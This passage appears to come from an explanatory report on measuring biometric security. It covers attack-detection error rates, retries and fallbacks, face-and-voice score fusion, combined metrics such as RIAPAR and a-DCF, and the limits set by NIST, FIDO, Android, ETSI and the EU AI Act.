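Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST* reports that the company's algorithm placed first among 56 entries in one of the test's two scenarios in August 2025, lowering the FNMR from 1% to 0.30% by removing 5% of the images. Out of 10,000 images, that means refusing 500 to prevent about 71 errors, so roughly six in seven refusals are unnecessary. This is worthwhile for a selfie, which takes seconds to retake, but with a single frame from a security camera it could mean losing usable evidence. Progress has been slow, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests resume*, and some of the best algorithms are several years old.

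All of these figures concern misses. Removing poor pictures might leave the false match rate unchanged or raise it, since Cuellar and colleagues found the most false matches near full quality. An owner who relies on a quality check for security should therefore plot the same curve for false matches.

### Retries and fallbacks

A biometric system's owner has to decide what happens when the system can't process a sample. Suppose a bank's attack detector gives no answer on 10% of fakes and misses 1% of the rest. If the bank treats no answer as a pass, 10.9% of fakes get through the detector, and an attacker who learns to cause the failure, perhaps by overexposing the picture, gets through every time. If the bank treats no answer as an attack, only 0.9% of fakes get through, but it turns away more genuine customers. If the detector gives no answer on 2% of genuine customers and wrongly flags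 1% of the rest, the bank turns away about 3% of them instead of 1%.

Refusing to return a result isn't always safe. A watchlist camera that can't process a face raises no alert, which helps anyone trying to avoid detection. At a border gate, an officer can manually check a traveller whose face the system can't process. But on a busy street, stopping everyone with an unreadable face would be impractical and far more intrusive than the watchlist search itself.

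Retries help when the problem is temporary. If 1% of customers can never pass the selfie check and the rest fail each attempt 4% of the time by chance, allowing three attempts reduces the overall failure rate from about 5% to 1%, and further attempts barely change it. In ISO/IEC's terms, a retake can improve fidelity but not character, so a customer with a worn fingertip needs another trait, a password or a member of staff. More attempts also give an attacker more chances, so the system should offer the alternative early.

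The alternative then becomes another way in. Let $p_b$ be the chance that an attacker gets past the biometric check and $p_f$ the chance of getting past the fallback. If the attacker can try both and the outcomes are independent, the chance of success is

$$1-(1-p_b)(1-p_f) \ge \max(p_b,\,p_f)$$

An attacker with a 0.1% chance of beating the selfie check and a 5% chance of beating the password reset succeeds about 5.1% of the time. Making the selfie check ten times stronger lowers this only to about 5.0%. An attacker can fail the selfie check on purpose and reach the password reset every time, so this fallback should not be weighted by how often honest customers use it. If 3% of them do, the weighted average is about 0.25%, which greatly understates the attacker's chance of success.

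Human review may be a stronger fallback, but only while there are enough reviewers. A bank with 10,000 applications a day and a refusal rate of 2% needs 200 video calls a day. If the rate reaches 20% on dark evenings, it needs 2,000. Such an increase is realistic, given how sharply some detectors' refusals rose in the low-light test. Unless the bank lets the queue grow, it will have to rush the calls or loosen the check, either of which would help an attacker.

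### When one of several traits is missing or fake

With two traits, a customer who can't use one can still use the other, which seems to solve the problem. The effect on security depends on how the system combines them. Suppose a bank checks face and voice, scoring each from 0 to 1. Genuine customers average 0.8 on each trait, and strangers average 0.2. Within each group, the two scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The bank accepts anyone whose two scores average at least 0.5.

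A stranger who doesn't try to imitate the user is accepted about once in 90,000 attempts. A thief whose fake face scores 0.95 needs only 0.05 from the voice matcher, and the thief's own voice scores at least that 93% of the time. One excellent fake is therefore usually enough to get the thief accepted, even though the thief's voice scores no better than a stranger's.

Weighing the scores as statistical evidence doesn't necessarily help. A fake face might produce a score a million times more likely to come from the customer than from a stranger, while the thief's voice produces one a thousand times more likely to come from a stranger. Multiplying the two ratios still favours the customer by a thousand to one. The calculation assumes that impostors show their own faces, so it gives the wrong result when a thief uses a fake one.

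A minimum score for each trait works much better. If the bank requires at least 0.5 on both, the same thief succeeds about once in 740 attempts. However, the system then rejects about one in 370 genuine customers, compared with one in 90,000 when it averages the scores.

A missing trait creates a similar choice. If the system averages whatever scores it has, the thief can cover the microphone and pass with the face alone. If it counts the missing voice as zero, it stops the thief but also locks out nearly every customer who has lost their voice, since a typical face score of 0.8 gives an average of 0.4. Rejecting a fake this good on the face alone would require a threshold above 0.95, which would also reject about 93% of genuine faces. The bank could accept the face alone for checking a balance but require a strong fallback for a transfer.

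An ordinary test of the combined system would miss these weaknesses, because the impostors don't use fakes and all the sensors work. A tester should try a fake face, a fake voice and both together, then repeat the fake face with the microphone blocked and the fake voice with the camera blocked. As with types of fake, the highest of the five acceptance rates is the one that matters.

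## Combining the measures in one judgement

A bank choosing between two selfie checks may have, for each one, a false match rate, a false non-match rate, results for a dozen types of fake and a laboratory report on injection attacks. A single score for each check would make the choice easier. Two hypothetical systems show what that score would have to weigh.

| System | FNMR | FMR | IAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
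| X | 0.5% | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| Y | 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

X does better than Y on both figures that an accuracy benchmark reports. If the systems turn genuine users away only through false non-matches, X rejects 5,000 of a million genuine logins and Y rejects 20,000. Suppose the bank also receives 500 attempts by zero-effort impostors and 500 with fakes. On average, X admits 0.005 of the zero-effort impostors and 50 of the fakes, while Y admits 0.05 and 5. In total, X therefore admits about ten times as many impostors as Y.

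The result depends on the mix of attacks. Let $f$ be the share of impostor attempts that use a fake. The two systems admit equally many impostors when

$$0.1f+0.00001(1-f) = 0.01f+0.0001(1-f)$$

which gives an $f$ of about 0.1%. X admits fewer impostors only if there is less than one fake for every thousand zero-effort attempts. Impostors who choose victims they resemble would change this somewhat. If the resemblance multiplies both false match rates by ten, roughly what DHS found for the median system in its rally, the balance moves to one fake per hundred. Thieves who know that fakes work have little reason to stay below either figure, so Y is almost certainly the more secure system. Whether it is worth rejecting 15,000 more customers to keep out 45 more impostors is a separate question, and the combined scores answer it in different ways.

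### Adding rejections to accepted attacks

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC's standard for testing attack detectors introduced the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate:

$$\text{RIAPAR} = \text{FRR} + \text{IAPAR} = 1-\big[(1-\text{FRR})-\text{IAPAR}\big]$$

RIAPAR is called "relative" because of the bracket in the second form, which is the gap between the share of genuine users the system accepts and the share of fakes it accepts. A perfect system has a RIAPAR of 0, and one that accepts fakes as often as genuine users has a RIAPAR of 100%.

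ID R&D, which sells attack detectors, says the measure is mandatory under the new edition. In its example, the detector rejects 420 of 10,000 genuine samples and the matcher rejects another 5, so the FRR is 4.25%. Out of 1,000 fakes, 4 pass the detector and 3 of those also match, so the IAPAR is 0.3%. The RIAPAR is the sum of the two rates, 4.55%. The company argues that vendors will find it harder to advertise perfect security while hiding how many genuine customers they reject. The measure is an improvement on certificates that allow a BPCER of 15%, although ID R&D has an interest in saying so, since it promotes its own product as causing few false alarms.

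RIAPAR is 10.5% for X and 3% for Y, so Y is better by this measure. But adding the two rates gives a percentage point of rejected customers the same weight as a percentage point of accepted fakes. With a million genuine logins and 500 fakes, a percentage point is 10,000 rejections or five accepted fakes, so one accepted fake counts as much as 2,000 rejections. With 50 fakes, it would count as much as 20,000, although nobody at the bank chose either weight.

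The sum also omits the false match rate and injection attacks. It is 10% both for a system that rejects 1% of customers and accepts 9% of fakes and for one that rejects 9% of customers and accepts 1% of fakes. A buyer should therefore ask for the two rates separately, with the IAPAR given for the type of fake the system accepts most often.

### Weighting errors by frequency and cost

Researchers in speaker verification, where a system checks a claimed identity by voice, choose the weights openly. NIST has endorsed a detection cost function for its speaker recognition tests since 1996, according to *t-DCF* (2018). The function multiplies each error rate by the cost of that error and by a prior probability, which is the expected share of attempts in which that error can occur.

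The original function covered only genuine users and zero-effort impostors. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, extended it to fakes. In a notation adapted from *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024), the formula is

$$\text{a-DCF} = C_{\text{rej}}\,\pi_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{rej}} + C_{\text{imp}}\,\pi_{\text{imp}}\,P_{\text{imp}} + C_{\text{fake}}\,\pi_{\text{fake}}\,P_{\text{fake}}$$

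Each $C$ is a cost and each $\pi$ is a prior. $P_{\text{rej}}$ is the share of genuine users the whole system rejects, $P_{\text{imp}}$ is the share of zero-effort impostors it accepts, and $P_{\text{fake}}$ is the share of fakes it accepts, all at the same threshold. The "a" stands for "architecture-agnostic", because the formula works however the system combines its detector and matcher.

The older t-DCF, or tandem detection cost function, builds the same three error rates from separate tests of the two parts. If $M$ is the share of fakes that the matcher accepts, then

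$$\begin{aligned}\text{t-DCF} = {} & C_{\text{rej}}\,\pi_{\text{gen}}\,[\text{BPCER}+(1-\text{BPCER})\,\text{FNMR}] \\ & + C_{\text{imp}}\,\pi_{\text{imp}}\,(1-\text{BPCER})\,\text{FMR} + C_{\text{fake}}\,\pi_{\text{fake}}\,\text{APCER}\times M\end{aligned}$$

This follows the version in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020), which assumes that the detector and the matcher make independent decisions. If they don't, the last term will be wrong. The a-DCF avoids this problem because testers measure the accepted fakes directly.

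The organisers of the ASVspoof challenges ranked detectors by equal error rate in 2015 and 2017. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022) gives two reasons for the later move to the t-DCF. A detector's equal error rate does not always predict how well it will work alongside a matcher, and the threshold behind that rate doesn't suit a service such as telephone banking, where nearly every caller is genuine and attacks are rare. In exchange, the original t-DCF needs six numbers before anyone can calculate it: four costs and two priors. (The third prior follows because the three add up to 1.)

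Applying the a-DCF to X and Y shows how much those numbers matter. Suppose a rejected customer costs the bank $3 in staff time and lost business, and an admitted impostor costs $5,000. With a million genuine logins and 500 zero-effort impostors, the total costs are as follows.

| Attempts with fakes | Cost with X | Cost with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20,000 | $61,000 |
| 100 | $65,000 | $65,000 |
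| 500 | $265,000 | $85,000 |

The choice flips at about 100 fakes. Leaving out the zero-effort impostors, who hardly affect the totals, the number of fakes per million genuine logins at which the costs are equal is

$$A = \frac{15{,}000\,C_{\text{rej}}}{0.09\,C_{\text{fake}}}$$

If an admitted impostor cost $50,000, the choice would flip at only 10 fakes.

A bank can estimate the cost of a rejected customer fairly well. The cost of an admitted impostor is harder to estimate, partly because some of it falls on the victim. In its current guidelines, NIST expects an organisation to assess harm for every online service, but the result is a rating of low, moderate or high, according to Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4*. Someone still has to convert that rating into an amount before it can go into the formula.

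The number of fakes is the least certain input, and the bank's choice can change it. If the bank buys X on the assumption that only ten people in a million will try a fake, one of those ten will probably get in, and may come back or tell others. The formula treats the priors as fixed, which is reasonable for the lighting in customers' homes but not for the behaviour of thieves.

The break-even figure is therefore more useful than the score. To use it, the bank only needs to know whether the number of fakes could plausibly exceed 100 per million at some point during the contract. If so, Y is the safer purchase.

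Injection attacks and adversarial examples are hard to include in any of these sums, because laboratories that test injection attacks report no success rate, and the transfer success rate of adversarial examples depends on the surrogate models used. A combined score that omits these attacks counts them as zero, and entering a zero because a laboratory found nothing in 25 days would be no better.

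### What the rules require

Most rules set a separate limit for each measure rather than using a combined score, so a good result on one measure can't make up for a bad result on another.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), or SP 800-63-4, contain the US government's rules, with separate volumes for checking a new user's identity and for later logins. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) cover two programmes, one for the biometric parts of sign-in devices and one for remote identity checks. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* divides phones' biometric systems into three classes, of which Class 3 is the strongest. ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2025), usually called TS 119 461, covers identity checks for trust services in Europe. The table includes ETSI's rules for validating physical identity documents, to which the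 first three measures don't apply.

| Rules | False matches or accepts | Rejected genuine users | Accepted fakes | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, identity checks | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | below 7% | controls and tests, no limit |
| NIST, logins | 1 in 10,000 | below 5%, recommended | below 7%, recommended | sensor checks recommended, no limit |
| FIDO, sign-in devices | 1% or 0.01% | 7% or 5% | 15% or 7% for each type | no requirement |
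| FIDO, remote identity checks | 1% or 0.033% | 7% or 5% | 7% for each type, 4% overall | vendor documents its protection |
| Android, Class 3 | 1 in 50,000 | 10% | 7% overall, 40% for any one type | secure pipeline, no limit |
| ETSI, identity documents | – | – | – | protection required, no limit |

NIST's figures for rejected users are false non-match rates, while FIDO and Android limit the false reject rate. FIDO's summary table assigns the two false accept limits to different levels than the text of its rules for sign-in devices does, so a buyer should ask which limit a product met.

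These rules would give conflicting verdicts on X and Y even if every test measured their error rates exactly. Neither system would meet NIST's limits for identity checks, because X accepts too many fakes and Y misses too many true matches. Y would meet NIST's limits for logins, provided its false match rate held for every demographic group. X would break only a recommendation, because the 7% limit on fakes isn't mandatory for logins. FIDO would pass Y for remote identity checks and fail X. Under Android's rules, X would be in Class 2 and Y in no class, because Y's false match rate is five times the limit. The verdicts differ because the organisations give different weight to zero-effort impostors. That weight is large for a phone, which a stranger might pick up and try.

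A 7% limit is less strict than it may sound because it applies to a single attempt or transaction. NIST allows up to ten consecutive failed logins before imposing delays if the system has a suitable attack detector. If the attempts were independent, a fake with a 7% chance of success on each would get in within ten attempts about 52% of the time. NIST reduces this risk by allowing biometrics only together with a physical device the user has, such as a phone, so a thief would usually have to steal that as well.

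The limit has also been negotiated. A draft of the login rules recommended an IAPAR below 15%. In its comments on the draft, the vendor FaceTec urged NIST to require zero, a rate no finite test could prove, and NIST settled on 7%.

Android's limits for fakes rely partly on an average, which can hide a weakness to one type of fake. A Class 3 phone can accept one type up to 40% of the time if it rejects the others often enough, although Android strongly recommends a limit of 7% for every type. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that even the 7% average should be closer to 1%. Android's test method is stricter than its limits because testers try each type of fake at a range of angles, find the position that unlocks the phone most reliably, and measure the success rate there.

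Other conditions get less attention than impostors do. For identity checks, NIST requires tests in conditions much like those of actual use, and no demographic group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. Proving compliance takes a large test when error rates are low. To distinguish a false match rate of 1.25 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000, a tester needs roughly 64 false matches, or 640,000 comparisons within each group. That takes more than 1,100 people per group, and more still after allowing for comparisons that share people.

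None of these rules sets a limit on the transfer of adversarial examples. Android comes closest to discussing them when it excludes from its test attacks that don't copy the user's face, such as patterns that work like a master key. Android thinks it plausible that research will show these attacks work on face systems with depth sensors, and promises to revise the test if it does.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and, where appropriate, to take measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. It sets no error rate for any of this. The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses covers a police watchlist camera but not the bank's selfie check, because the list excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

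These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. McConvey (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement reshapes Europe's technology strategy*, reports that the Act's rules on AI disclosure, deepfake labels and the most powerful models were enforceable by August 2026. A police force buying a camera shouldn't assume that Article 15 already binds the vendor.

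ETSI's specification has a nearer deadline. Singal reported that testing for qualified trust services is due by the end of 2026, and Biometric Update's *Namirial obtains ETSI certification for remote identity proofing* reports that an EU regulation makes the specification a requirement for conformity assessments. For identity documents, the specification requires protection against recorded or artificially generated video. A note suggests CEN/TS 18099 as a possible basis for this protection but does not require it.

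### Attacks that leave no record

Counting attacks on the live system is an alternative to laboratory testing, and it might seem simpler. Vendors sell such monitoring. iProov (2025), for example, advertises a round-the-clock monitoring service alongside its 0% results in certification tests.

Monitoring can record only the attacks that something detects. If a detector blocks $B$ fakes and the system accepts a share $p$ of all fakes, the number it has let in is

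$$\frac{Bp}{1-p}$$

If a bank's log shows 90 blocked fakes and the system accepts 10% of fakes, it let in 10. If it accepts 90%, it let in 810. The log is the same in both cases, so the acceptance rate $p$ has to come from a test. If a fake always works, the log stays empty however many thieves use it. A fall in blocked attacks may therefore mean that thieves have given up, or that they have found a fake the system accepts more often.

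The 90 blocked fakes may be hard to count too. A detector with a BPCER of 1% also flags 10,000 of a million genuine customers, and a reviewer would have to separate the attacks from these false alarms.

Victims can supply some of the missing records. For identity checks, NIST requires the service to send a notice to a validated address after a successful check and explain how to dispute it. If 12 people report that they never opened an account, the bank knows of at least 12 failures it had recorded as successes. The true number is higher, by an unknown amount, because some victims don't read the notice or respond. The reports also don't show whether the thief used a mask, an injected video or a natural resemblance, so the bank can't use them to estimate the priors for each kind of attack.

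The bank can fix part of this by having its own testers attack the live system without warning the staff who monitor it. If they submit 200 fakes and 14 get through, the bank can estimate a 7% success rate for those fakes on the version its customers use. The test still doesn't show how often criminals use the same fakes. Monitoring remains useful for detecting patterns such as one device opening many accounts or a rise in rejections after a new phone comes out.

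### Tuning to a published limit

Publishing a limit gives vendors a reason to work on the test instead of the product. A vendor could train a detector to recognise the materials on Android's list of recommended fingerprint fakes, which includes gelatine, latex paint and two kinds of wood or craft glue, but leave it weak against other materials. Vendors may also choose a lenient laboratory. The Biometrics Security iTC (2023), an expert group, told NIST that the 2017 edition of the ISO/IEC standard mainly defined what testers should report and gave little guidance on how to test. Two laboratories could therefore report the same IAPAR after tests of very different difficulty.

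The objection is weaker than it seems when applied to the limit itself. FIDO expects vendors to aim well below its limits, because a product close to a limit will often fail by chance. Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attempts with each of 14 types of fake, and the limit is 7% for each type. A product with a true acceptance rate of 5% for every type would pass all 14 about one time in seven, while one with a true rate of 3% would pass more than nine times in ten. Tuning against listed fakes can also do some good, since a detector that reliably stops printed photos forces thieves to use something more expensive.

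The harm comes mostly from vendors knowing the test material. FIDO's rules for software tested remotely forbid the laboratory from sharing test images with the vendor, and NIST concealed the attack types in its test of passive detectors. ETSI similarly recommends that services checking identity documents add some randomness to which security features they examine, so that forgers can't concentrate on a few. A test can publish its limit and still use secret, changing fakes, because a vendor needs to know how many fakes its system may accept but not which ones the laboratory will use.

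Combined scores are easier to exploit than separate limits, because a vendor can improve whichever part is easiest. In ID R&D's example, the system has a RIAPAR of 4.55%. If loosening its detector lowered the false reject rate from 4.25% to 2% and raised the IAPAR from 0.3% to 2%, the RIAPAR would improve to 4%, but accepted fakes would rise from 3 to 20 per thousand. A separate 1% limit on accepted fakes would prevent that trade, and the vendor could then compete on rejecting fewer customers.
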